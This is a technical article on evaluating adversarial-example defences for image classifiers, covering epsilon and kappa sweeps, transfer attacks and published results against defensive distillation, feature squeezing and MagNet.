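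Success usually rises with the budget, but transfer attacks can be an exception. When Sharma and Chen attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model with targeted PGD images built on three undefended networks, success peaked at 68.5% at an epsilon of 0.6 and did not improve at budgets up to 1.0. The attack does not use the model under test, so it cannot adjust to a smaller change when a larger one works less well. An attacker could still pick the best of several budgets, and carrying successes forward from smaller budgets to larger ones has the same effect.

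Passing all these checks does not prove that a defence is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence might satisfy their whole list.

### Covering every budget in one run

A sweep with PGD needs a separate run for each budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, so one run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Suppose the smallest L-infinity distortions it finds for five images are 2/255, 5/255, 7/255, 11/255 and 30/255. Two of the five need more than 8/255, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is 40%. It is 20% at 16/255 and zero at 32/255. An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has a distortion of zero.

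AttackBench calculates robust accuracy in the same way. The attack must minimise the same norm that the budget uses. The standard CW attack minimises L2 distortion, so its results give a curve of accuracy against L2 budgets but underestimate what an attacker could achieve within an L-infinity budget. CW's kappa must also be 0. FMN, a fast minimum-norm attack, has versions for several norms, and HO-FMN tunes FMN's loss function and step-size schedule to the model under test.

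A binary search can produce the same curve with a fixed-budget attack. The tester runs PGD on an image at 128/255, then at 64/255 if the attack succeeds or 192/255 if it fails, and continues to halve the interval. Eight runs per image are enough to find the smallest successful budget to the nearest 1/255. This takes about as much computation as a grid of eight budgets but gives a much finer curve.

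Both methods can overestimate the distance if the search fails, and gradient masking affects them as it affects PGD. A sensible check is to run a strong PGD attack at two or three fixed budgets. If PGD finds an adversarial example closer to the original input than the recorded distance, that distance is too large, and the tester can replace it with the smaller one.

### Adversarially trained models beyond their training budget

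Mądry and colleagues swept their own models with PGD. At budgets below the one used in training, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. The MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply just above its training budget of 0.3. Shaeiri and colleagues measured this kind of drop and tried to make models robust at larger budgets. They first trained a model at the usual budget, then trained it for five more rounds at a larger one. They tested all the models with 200-step PGD.

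| MNIST training budget | No attack | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |

| CIFAR-10 training budget | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Increasing the attack budget by a third removed nearly all of the model's accuracy on MNIST, whereas doubling the budget on CIFAR-10 left about a third of the accuracy. A coarse grid of epsilon values is therefore riskier on MNIST.

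The MNIST model's first layer offers a partial explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those ignored any pixel below a certain brightness. If the threshold were 0.35, noise of 0.3 on a black background would have no effect, but noise of 0.4 could pass at every background pixel. The thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because when they built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

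Extra training at 0.4 moved the sharp drop in accuracy on MNIST without reducing accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy suffered severely, and the model trained for 32/255 classified only a third of clean images correctly. Its 16% accuracy under attack at that budget is not much better than the 10% expected from guessing, yet it would rank first in a sweep that reported only the 32/255 column.

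*Feature Squeezing* reports a defence that apparently avoids the sharp drop in accuracy with less computation than PGD training. At an epsilon of 0.4, the PGD-trained MNIST model had 14.84% accuracy on all 10,000 test images. An ordinary model behind a 1-bit filter, which turns every pixel black or white, had 87.60%, and the PGD-trained model behind the same filter had 94.21%. The attack was probably PGD, since a parallel experiment used FGSM for both training and attack. The attacker had full access to the model but did not know about the filter.

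The 94.21% was therefore measured against an oblivious attack, so it is only an upper limit on the accuracy under an informed one. The filter still restricts an informed attacker at this budget, because a change of 0.4, like one of 0.3, cannot push a black or white pixel past the cutoff of 0.5. The attacker can push only pixels that start between 0.1 and 0.9 past it, and on MNIST these are mostly at the edges of the strokes. *Feature Squeezing* did not test how much damage changing those pixels could do to the combined defence. At an epsilon of 0.5, every pixel can reach the cutoff, so a sweep of this defence has to go at least that far.

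High accuracy at 0.4 is not always welcome either, since changes within that budget can turn one digit into another.

A fall in accuracy beyond the training budget shows how little room there is for underestimating the attacker, though it does not refute a claim of robustness only up to that budget. If an attacker might reach 0.32 when the designers assumed 0.3, the MNIST model is a poor choice, even if it scores well at 0.3.

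Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255 has improved considerably since these experiments, from 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' model in 2017 to 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' in 2024. But RobustBench compares models only at that budget, and two with the same score could differ widely at 12/255. Anyone choosing between them for a security use would have to run the attacks at several budgets. Above 8/255, human viewers would also need to check the perturbed images.

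## Sweeping the confidence parameter: demanding a wider margin

Kappa does not limit the distortion, so a tester who sweeps it has to measure distortion as well as the success rate.

Raising kappa helps an attack only when the model it optimises against differs from the system it has to fool. That system may be another model, or the same model behind a filter or detector. In a direct attack on a plain classifier, crossing the decision boundary is enough. An image that meets a kappa of 20 would also count as a success at 0, so a higher kappa mainly adds distortion. If a direct CW attack fails at kappa 0, the tester should improve the search rather than raise kappa.

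### A procedure for kappa

1. Choose the images and target classes, and keep them the same throughout. On the source model, which is the model the attack optimises against, record how many logits the true class leads by on each unaltered image.
2. Run the attack at kappa 0 to get the baseline distortion.
3. Raise kappa in steps of about half the median lead. In the linear model, raising kappa by the full lead adds as much distortion as it took to reach the boundary.
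4. Repeat the whole search for the constant c at every kappa.
5. For each image, record the distortion, whether the attack reached the margin on the source model, and whether the image fooled the system under test.
6. Stop when the attack often misses the margin on the source model, or when the distortion passes the limit for the test.

Step 4 matters because a wider margin needs a larger c. In the linear example, the true class leads by 2 logits and the weights have an L2 norm of 1.4. The smallest c that works is 2 × (2 + kappa) / 1.4², which is about 2 at kappa 0 and 12 at kappa 10. If the tester kept c at 2 and raised kappa from 0 to 10, the attack would stop at the same image. Success and distortion would not change, and the defence would appear to resist stronger attacks.

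On a real MNIST network at kappa 0, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with more distortion than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distortion within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. Small differences in distortion between neighbouring kappa values may therefore come from the search for c. A tester should also repeat the largest kappa with more iterations, since the attack has to change the input more.

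Step 5 separates two kinds of failure. If the attack reached the margin but the image did not fool the system under test, the defence may have worked. A search that never reached the margin gives no evidence about the defence. Some code returns the original image after such a search, and a defended model will usually classify that image correctly, so a tester who records only the final label would wrongly credit the defence.

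### Why equal kappa is not equal strength

Kappa is a difference between logits, although some papers describe it as a gap in probability. Softmax makes a class's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so a class with a logit of 4 is about 7.4 times as probable as one with a logit of 2. Chen and colleagues mistakenly write that a class's logit is proportional to its probability, which would make the first class only twice as probable.

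Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes every lead ten times larger. The same kappa is then equivalent to a kappa one-tenth as large on the original model. The table shows this for the linear example, where the original lead grows from 2 to 20 and the norm of the weights from 1.4 to 14.

| Kappa | L2 distortion, original logits | L2 distortion, logits × 10 |
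|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 8.57 | 2.14 |
| 100 | Impossible | 8.57 |

A kappa of 10 on the second model requires the same image as a kappa of 1 on the first. A kappa of 100 on the first model would need a distortion of 73, but the distortion of an MNIST image cannot exceed 28. At kappa 0 the two models need the same distortion, because the position of the boundary does not depend on the scale.

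Defensive distillation enlarges the logits because it divides them by a constant called the temperature, often 100, during training and removes the division afterwards. For the networks that Carlini and Wagner measured, a kappa of 10 on the undistilled network corresponds roughly to a kappa of 830 on the distilled one.

The large logits also explain much of the defence's early success. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the softmax inputs back down and made two other minor changes to an existing attack. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (-0.05) between the temperature and the L2 distortion their own attack needed.

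Dividing kappa by the source model's median lead on clean images removes the effect of logit scale. In the example, a kappa of 10 is five times the median lead on the first model and half the median lead on the second. Two models with the same lead can still differ in how much their logits respond to a change in the image, so attacks run at the same ratio can produce different distortions.

### Comparing results at equal distortion

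Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) suggest a better comparison in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*. They run the CW attack at several values of kappa, group the resulting images by L2 distortion, and compare success rates within each group. They first adjust the defences to have similar accuracy on ordinary images, because a defence could otherwise gain robustness by giving up accuracy.

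Their settings show that a kappa value means little by itself. They looked at attacked images and set a limit for each dataset, above which the attack's intention became visible. They then chose kappa values that produced images within that limit.

| Dataset | L2 limit | Kappa values |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0 | 0, 5, 10, 15 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 1.0 | 0, 20, 40, 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |

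A kappa of 40 would be too strong for this test on MNIST but is a moderate setting on CIFAR-10. Testing at only one low kappa can also mislead. Ge and colleagues cite a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, which resisted CW at low kappa but failed when kappa was slightly higher.

They used the same comparison to improve the attack. For each defence, they trained 16 models and built images against eight of them at once. Within the same L2 limit, these images fooled other models significantly more often than images built against a single model. The success rate rose again when they kept only images that also fooled at least five of seven more models. A tester who only raised kappa against one source model would underestimate what an attacker could do with the same distortion.

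Grouping has a weakness: each group contains different images, and the low-distortion groups include many that were already close to a boundary. To avoid this, a tester can find the smallest distortion at which the attack succeeded on each image at any kappa, then plot the share of all images on which it succeeded within each L2 limit. This assumes the attacker can try several values of kappa. If the attacker has only one attempt, the tester should choose kappa in advance using other models.

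### The transfer test against defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner introduced high-kappa attacks as a general test of defences. A defence has to stop transfer attacks from an undefended model, even if it blocks direct attacks by hiding its gradients.

They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and transferred images from one to the other at kappa values from 0 to 40. Success rose roughly linearly until kappa reached 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation at a temperature of 100, success still reached 100%, but only at a kappa of 40, twice the margin needed without the defence. In both tests, kappa sets the margin on the undefended source network, so the distilled network's large logits do not affect the comparison.

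Chen and colleagues repeated the distillation test with CW and EAD, varying the confidence parameter in steps of 5, and also measured distortion. The table shows their results for randomly chosen target classes. For EAD, they kept the successful image with the lowest combined L1 and L2 penalty.

| Kappa | CW success | CW L2 | EAD success | EAD L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
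| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

Testing only at kappa 0 would have made the distilled network look almost invulnerable to transferred attacks, while testing only at kappa 60 would have understated CW's success by about 20 percentage points. Iterative FGSM, with epsilon set to the smallest value that fooled the source network, transferred less than 2% of the time. This result can fairly be compared with CW at kappa 0 but not at kappa 40, because a larger epsilon would also have moved the images further past the boundary.

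CW's success rate peaked at 87.4% here, below the 100% in the original test. The papers do not explain the difference, but success depended heavily on the target class. For the easiest target class, CW succeeded every time at kappa values from 35 to 60. For the hardest, its success rate peaked at 30.5% at a kappa of 35, and it never succeeded at 55 or above. EAD still reached the hardest target 87.0% of the time at a kappa of 50.

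### Transferring attacks to an adversarially trained model

The MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD at an epsilon of 0.3 was a harder test. Their laboratory ran a public competition to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. Their results show what happened when attackers could make larger changes, but do not refute the claim that the model is robust within the limit.

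They drew 1,000 random test images and built attacks on three undefended networks at once, each with the same architecture as the defended model but ordinary training. The targeted attacks aimed at a random wrong class. For PGD and iterative FGSM, the table gives the results at the epsilon with the highest success rate.

| Attack | Kappa | Targeted success | L2 | Untargeted success | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
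| CW | 10 | 1.1% | 2.48 | 4.9% | 1.70 |
| CW | 30 | 69.4% | 4.86 | 71.3% | 3.70 |
| CW | 50 | 92.9% | 8.04 | 99.1% | 5.60 |
| CW | 70 | 34.8% | 10.88 | 99.0% | 8.10 |
| EAD | 10 | 27.4% | 3.21 | 39.9% | 2.64 |
| EAD | 30 | 85.8% | 5.18 | 94.5% | 4.19 |
| EAD | 50 | 98.5% | 7.71 | 99.6% | 5.84 |
| EAD | 70 | 67.2% | 10.36 | 99.8% | 7.72 |
| PGD | - | 68.5% | 8.95 | 99.9% | 13.27 |
| Iterative FGSM | - | 75.1% | 7.41 | 99.8% | 10.66 |

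At a kappa of 10, targeted CW fooled the model with only 11 of the 1,000 images. At 50 it succeeded with 929, but the average distortion had more than tripled, to 8.04. That is close to the difference between real digits of different classes, and at 70 the average was well above that difference.

PGD and CW at a kappa of 30 had almost the same targeted success rate, but PGD needed nearly twice the L2 distortion. EAD at a kappa of 30 beat both gradient attacks with less L1 and L2 distortion than either. In the untargeted case, all four attacks could reach at least 99% success, but they differed in how much they changed the image.

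EAD also beat CW at every kappa in the targeted case, but comparing the attacks at equal kappa exaggerates EAD's advantage when kappa is low. At a kappa of 10, EAD succeeded about 25 times as often as CW but with about 30% more L2 distortion. When Sharma and Chen ran EAD with a tenth of the usual L1 penalty, its average L2 distortion was 2.49, almost identical to CW's, and it succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for CW. At a kappa of 50, EAD with the usual penalty had both a higher success rate and lower L2 distortion than CW.

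The number of source models mattered as much as kappa. Against one source model, targeted CW at a kappa of 50 succeeded 51.5% of the time with an average distortion of 5.46. Against three, it succeeded 69.4% of the time at a kappa of 30, with a distortion of 4.86. Attacking several models therefore increased success while reducing distortion, and raising kappa could not do both.

Sharma and Chen argue that EAD can fool the model with little visible distortion even when a few pixels change by almost their full range. Their sample images support this at a kappa of 10, where untargeted EAD images looked much cleaner than PGD images at an epsilon of 0.8. Both sets had the same average L-infinity distortion, but PGD's L2 distortion was far higher. But at that kappa, EAD succeeded only 39.9% of the time. The success rates above 98% came from images with more than twice the L2 distortion, and none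 of those are among the samples.

### Retraining the model for larger changes

A natural response to attacks beyond 0.3 is to train the model at a higher epsilon. Sharma and Chen tried this with PGD.

| Training epsilon | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD at the same epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

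Every larger epsilon up to 1.0 also gave 11.35%, except 0.7, which gave 10.28%. These are exactly the shares of 1s and 7s in the MNIST test set, so each network had learned to give every image the same label. Sharma and Chen concluded that this kind of training could not succeed above 0.3, and found this understandable because such large changes are clearly visible.

Later work showed that training at 0.4 is possible. Shaeiri and colleagues found that the training loss stopped falling at epsilons above about 0.35 when they started from random weights. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference. Starting from a model already trained at 0.3 solved the problem, and so did raising epsilon gradually from zero. The gradual method gave 91% accuracy under PGD at 0.4.

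Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain why a large budget can produce a constant classifier. They prove that for a linear model, once the budget is large enough, no weights do better than all zeros, which give every image the same output. Deep networks usually start with weights close to zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a large budget made the gradients small at the start of training, so the network had trouble leaving that region. A layer can also stop responding to its input, after which the layers before it receive no gradient and cannot recover.

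They too gradually raised the budget to 0.4 on MNIST, and tested the networks with several attacks. The table compares raising the budget gradually with keeping it at 0.4 throughout.

| Attack at epsilon 0.4 | Constant budget | Gradually raised budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100-step PGD | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 steps | 80.4% | 83.2% |

Even the constant budget worked here, so the collapse in 2017 was not inevitable. Liu and colleagues found that a constant budget needs a more careful choice of learning rate. In the network trained with the gradual method, the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, caused about twice as many errors as PGD. So PGD missed many adversarial examples, and the 91% that Shaeiri and colleagues measured with PGD is probably too high as well.

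Training at 0.4 may also help against CW and EAD. Shaeiri and colleagues attacked their models with PGD at an L2 budget of 5, which is close to the average distortion of targeted CW at a kappa of 30. The model trained at 0.3 kept about 30% accuracy, and the one trained at 0.3 and then at 0.4 kept about 60%. Neither study repeated the kappa sweep, so we don't know how far the extra training would shift that curve.

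### Why success fell at a kappa of 70

In the targeted attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model, raising kappa from 50 to 70 cut CW's success from 92.9% to 34.8% and EAD's from 98.5% to 67.2%. Sharma and Chen do not explain the fall. It could mean that very distorted images transfer less well, or that the attacks often failed to reach the margin on the three source networks.

Several of their results point to the second explanation:

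- **Only the hardest version of the attack failed.** Untargeted success stayed at 99% or above. With a single source model, targeted CW was still improving at 70, where it reached 75.8%. A targeted attack on three models has to find one image that all three assign to the same chosen class by a wide margin.
- **The pixels had little room left.** The largest change to any pixel in the successful CW images averaged 0.994, when the maximum is 1.
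- **A different search did much better.** With a very small L1 penalty, EAD has almost the same objective as CW but uses another optimisation method. At a kappa of 70 it succeeded 74.3% of the time, more than twice as often as CW, and its average L2 distortion was lower, at 9.99.

The last result is the strongest evidence. If heavy distortion alone had stopped the images from transferring, two attacks with nearly the same objective should have been affected about equally. CW's search probably missed many images that would have worked. One possible reason is that CW uses the tanh function to keep pixels in range, and tanh is almost flat near black and white, where large changes push the pixels.

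Chen and colleagues, who included Sharma, give the same explanation for the fall in the distillation test. They write that the optimiser may fail to find a suitable image when kappa is large. Attacks aimed at the hardest target classes also failed first in that test, as expected if this explanation is right.

Poor transfer may also have contributed, and the evidence does not establish whether the remaining failures occurred because the search fell short or because no valid image could reach the required margin. Success rates on the source networks would help to separate these causes, but Sharma and Chen report success only on the defended model. A fall in success at high kappa is therefore not evidence that the defence resists stronger attacks, since an attacker could use the images generated at a kappa of 50 instead.

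### Averages that leave out the failures

These studies average distortion only over the images on which the attack succeeded. When kappa is low, those may be the few images that were easiest to attack. For targeted CW, the average distortion is 2.48 over 11 images at a kappa of 10, and 10.88 over 348 images at a kappa of 70. With one source model, the success rate at a kappa of 10 was 0.1%, so the average distortion of 1.11 comes from a single image.

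The bias can be large. In the distillation test, the 1.1% of CW images that transferred at kappa 0 had an average L2 distortion of 1.03. That is about half the average of 1.97 that Chen and colleagues measured on the undefended network, where CW at kappa 0 succeeded on every image.

A weak attack can also appear more subtle than a strong one. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions on the hardest MNIST targets, the attack based on probabilities had an average distortion of 2.93, against 6.03 for the one based on logits. But the probability-based attack succeeded only 18% of the time, so its average left out the images that needed large changes.

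A tester can avoid the problem by reporting the median over all images and counting each failure as an infinite distortion. For targeted CW against Mądry and colleagues' model, the median would be infinite at kappa values of 10 and 70, where the attack failed on most images, and finite at 30 and 50. To measure how much more distortion a wider margin requires, the tester should separately compare distortion across kappa values, using only the images that reached the margin on the source model at every value.

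## Testing defences that filter or reject inputs

When a defence can reject an image, the attacker has to fool the model and get past the check. A stronger attack is more likely to fool the model but may be easier to detect, so success does not always rise with epsilon or kappa. Researchers have varied attack strength against three such defences: feature squeezing, MagNet and a detector that uses local intrinsic dimensionality. All three did well in their original tests in 2017 and 2018.

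### How feature squeezing decides

The detector scores each filter by the total change it makes to the model's class probabilities, and uses the highest score. The MNIST version has two filters. One turns each pixel black or white, and the other replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 block. The CIFAR-10 version has three filters. One rounds colours to 32 levels, another is the same median filter, and the third averages similar-looking patches from a wider area.

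The detector rejects an image if its score exceeds 0.0029 on MNIST or 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. The score is twice the probability that filtering moves between classes, because any probability one class gains must come from the others. These thresholds correspond to moving about 0.15% of the probability on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10. A stricter CIFAR-10 threshold would reject too many ordinary photographs, because filtering changes the model's predictions on them much more than on digits.

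A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Feature Squeezing* reports that the detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 84.5% on CIFAR-10, while wrongly rejecting 4.0% and 4.9% of ordinary images. When false alarms were limited to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10, detection fell to 78.8% and 61.9%.

The overall figure for CIFAR-10 also hides large differences between attacks. In the next table, the last column multiplies each attack's success rate on the undefended model by the share of successes that the detector missed. The result is only an estimate, because the detection rates come from about half of the images.

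| Attack on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | L2 | Success, no defence | Caught | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.86 | 85% | 21% | about 67% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.008 | 0.37 | 92% | 55% | about 41% |
| CW, next class | 0.034 | 0.29 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CW, least likely class | 0.042 | 0.36 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The two oldest and simplest attacks did best, with budgets of only about 4/255 and 2/255. *Feature Squeezing* suggests that these attacks make larger changes than the filters can undo. With the median filter in place, the model correctly classified 87% of the CW images aimed at the next class but only 38% of the FGSM images. The average of 84.5% is high partly because six of the eleven attacks were versions of CW. Against FGSM, the CIFAR-10 detector was already failing at a budget well below the customary limit of 8/255.

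### Raising the strength against feature squeezing

Sharma and Chen used the same models and thresholds, with 100 random test images from each dataset. They built every attack on the undefended model and ignored the detector. The table gives their untargeted results. For iterative FGSM, they report only the lowest epsilon that gave the highest success rate.

| Dataset | Attack | Kappa | Success | L2 | L-infinity |
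|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | CW | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | CW | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | EAD | 10 | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | EAD | 20 | 80% | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | EAD | 40 | 97% | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Iterative FGSM | - | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
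| CIFAR-10 | CW | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM | - | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |

On CIFAR-10, untargeted CW succeeded 32% of the time even at a kappa of 10, the lowest setting, although the original tests had caught every CW image. The results differ because the original tests used only targeted CW, which also had a 0% success rate at a kappa of 10 in Sharma and Chen's tests. Targeted CW needed a kappa of 50 to succeed more than 90% of the time. A sweep of targeted attacks alone would therefore have missed the weakness at a kappa of 10.

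The black-and-white filter explains much of the pattern on MNIST because it erases any change of less than 0.5 to a pixel that started black or white. EAD puts more of its change into a few pixels, so more of it survives, which probably explains EAD's large lead over CW at kappa values of 10 and 20. Iterative FGSM spreads its changes widely and reached 100% success only at an epsilon of 0.9. Its average L2 distortion was then 10.17, which is enough to replace one digit with another, so we can learn almost nothing about the detector from success at that budget.

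### The same results under the customary limits

The average L-infinity distortion in every row of Sharma and Chen's results, including the targeted attacks, exceeds the customary limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (0.031) for CIFAR-10. The closest to its limit is untargeted CW on CIFAR-10 at a kappa of 10, with an average of 0.033 and a success rate of 32%.

Some of those 32 images were probably within the limit, but the average doesn't show how many. The averages also seem to include images that the detector caught, because Sharma and Chen give distortions even where the success rate was zero. For iterative FGSM on CIFAR-10, the epsilons in their sample images include 0.008, 0.04 and 0.07. Success reached 100% at 0.07, but they do not give the success rate at 0.008 or 0.04.

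The CIFAR-10 attacks look much less extreme in the L2 norm. Ge and colleagues judged that the intention of an attack on this dataset became visible above an L2 distortion of 1.0. CW at a kappa of 30 had an average distortion of 0.71 and succeeded 78% of the time. Even at a kappa of 50, the average distortion corresponds to a PSNR of about 32 dB, slightly better than the 30 dB for FGSM at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, then, the sweep supports the same conclusion as the detector's own FGSM results. On MNIST, the detector caught all successful FGSM images and 98% of successful iterative FGSM images at about 0.3 in the original tests. Sharma and Chen's results do not contradict those figures.

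### Adaptive attacks and the problem with clipping

An attacker who knows about the filters can include them in the search. He, Wei and colleagues did this with a modified CW attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). They ran two copies of the model, one with the median filter and one without, and used the gradients of both. Rounding colours gives no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation and instead checked candidate images against the full detector. They also restarted the search from several random points.

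The attack succeeded on every image that the undefended model had classified correctly. The table gives the average L2 distortion for an untargeted attack on each part of the defence and on an early version of the full detector.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Median filter | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| Colour rounding | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.60 |

The median filter did not increase the distortion the attack needed once the attack took the filter into account. On CIFAR-10, beating the full detector took less distortion than beating colour rounding alone, probably because the search against rounding missed some adversarial examples closer to the original images. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so the detector rated them as more normal on average.

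He et al. also combined three other CIFAR-10 detectors and rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. The average distortion an attack needed rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

*Feature Squeezing* responds to He and colleagues' attack by rerunning it on a later version of the MNIST detector, which had a different model and a threshold about a hundred times stricter (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the two targeted versions on 44% and 24%.

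A success rate of 68% with no limit on distortion suggests a weak search. An attacker could submit a genuine picture of another digit, which the detector would accept about 96% of the time. Sharma and Chen's untargeted EAD at a kappa of 40 got past the same detector on 97% of their images without using any knowledge of it. EAD used more L2 distortion, 3.80 against 2.80, but an attack with unlimited distortion and full knowledge of the defence should not do worse than one with no knowledge of it.

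The 1% success rate at an epsilon of 0.3 is not a fair measure either, because the images were clipped to that limit after the attack had finished instead of being kept within it during the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses PGD to keep L-infinity attacks within the limit throughout the search.

Athalye and colleagues also have a better way to handle filters without a useful gradient, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack computes the model's output with the real filter, but computes the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough over many steps. With this method and others, they reached their chosen target class every time against a set of ImageNet defences that included colour rounding.

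A fair test of the MNIST detector would combine that method with PGD within a budget of 0.3 and penalise high detector scores. This attack would probably succeed more than 1% of the time, but evading the detector could still be hard. At that budget, few MNIST pixels can cross the filter's cutoff, so the black-and-white copy would stay close to the original digit. The attack would have to make the model misclassify that copy almost as confidently as the unfiltered image.

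*Feature Squeezing* also proposes choosing the filter's cutoff at random for each image. This reduced the unlimited attack's success from 68% to 17%. When the attack took three possible cutoffs into account, its success rose to about 47%, but its average L2 distortion also rose, from 2.80 to 3.63. Athalye and colleagues attack random defences more generally by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step.

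### MagNet and the dip at middle strengths

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained only on ordinary images, so they rebuild unusual images badly. A detector rejects an image if it differs too much from its rebuilt version, and the reformer passes rebuilt versions of the rest to the classifier. For MNIST, Meng and Chen set each detector's threshold to reject at most 0.1% of ordinary images.

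On CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's probabilities before and after rebuilding the image. Like feature squeezing, this check can fail on a high-confidence image because both probabilities are close to 1. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by 10 or 40 before computing the probabilities. For example, if the top class leads by 20 logits before rebuilding and 6.8 afterwards, the two probabilities differ by only 0.001, but after division by 10 they are 0.88 and 0.66. The divisor that helped most was larger at high kappa than at low kappa.

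MagNet was tested against untargeted CW attacks, with kappa values from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. With rejected images counted as correct, accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10, where it was lowest at mid-range kappa values.

Meng and Chen explain that mid-range changes are too large for the reformer to repair but too small for the detector to catch. Intermediate attack strengths are therefore the most dangerous.

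Their iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 show a similar effect.

| Budget | Accuracy without MagNet | Accuracy with MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| L2 of 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| L2 of 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| L-infinity of 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| L-infinity of 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |

Larger budgets did more damage to the unprotected classifier but less to the protected one. When a plain classifier's accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is probably faulty. With a detector, the rise can be real, because an oblivious attack uses the full budget even when this makes its inputs easier to detect. An informed attacker would use only part of a large budget, so the defence is no safer at 0.50 than at 0.25.

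The gradient attacks on MNIST were much too weak to test MagNet. Meng and Chen used epsilons of 0.005 and 0.010, whereas the customary limit is 0.3. Even the unprotected classifier kept 91.1% accuracy against FGSM at 0.010, so MagNet's 100% is very little evidence that the defence works.

### Attacks that got past MagNet

Lu and colleagues repeated the oblivious kappa sweep with EAD as well as CW. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and raised kappa in steps of 5. The table gives each attack's highest success rate.

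| Dataset | Attack | Kappa | Success | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 15 | 10% | 1.48 |
| MNIST | EAD | 15 | 90.2% | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 20 | 52% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 15 | 79.8% | 0.81 |

EAD succeeded with more L2 distortion than CW, nearly twice as much on MNIST and about six times as much on CIFAR-10. But CW could not match that success by making larger changes of the same kind, because the detector caught the stronger images it produced at higher kappa.

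These figures may exaggerate MagNet's weakness to EAD, because Lu and colleagues may have trained it badly. They trained every version they tested, and could not reproduce the strong results in the original paper even with its published training settings. Their standard MNIST version's accuracy against CW fell to about 90% at its lowest, compared with more than 99% in the original tests.

They also tried to strengthen the MNIST version by adding the two probability checks from the CIFAR-10 version, enlarging the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256, or doing both.

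| MNIST version | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best EAD success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| Added probability checks | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| Larger autoencoders | 99.24% | 94.3% |
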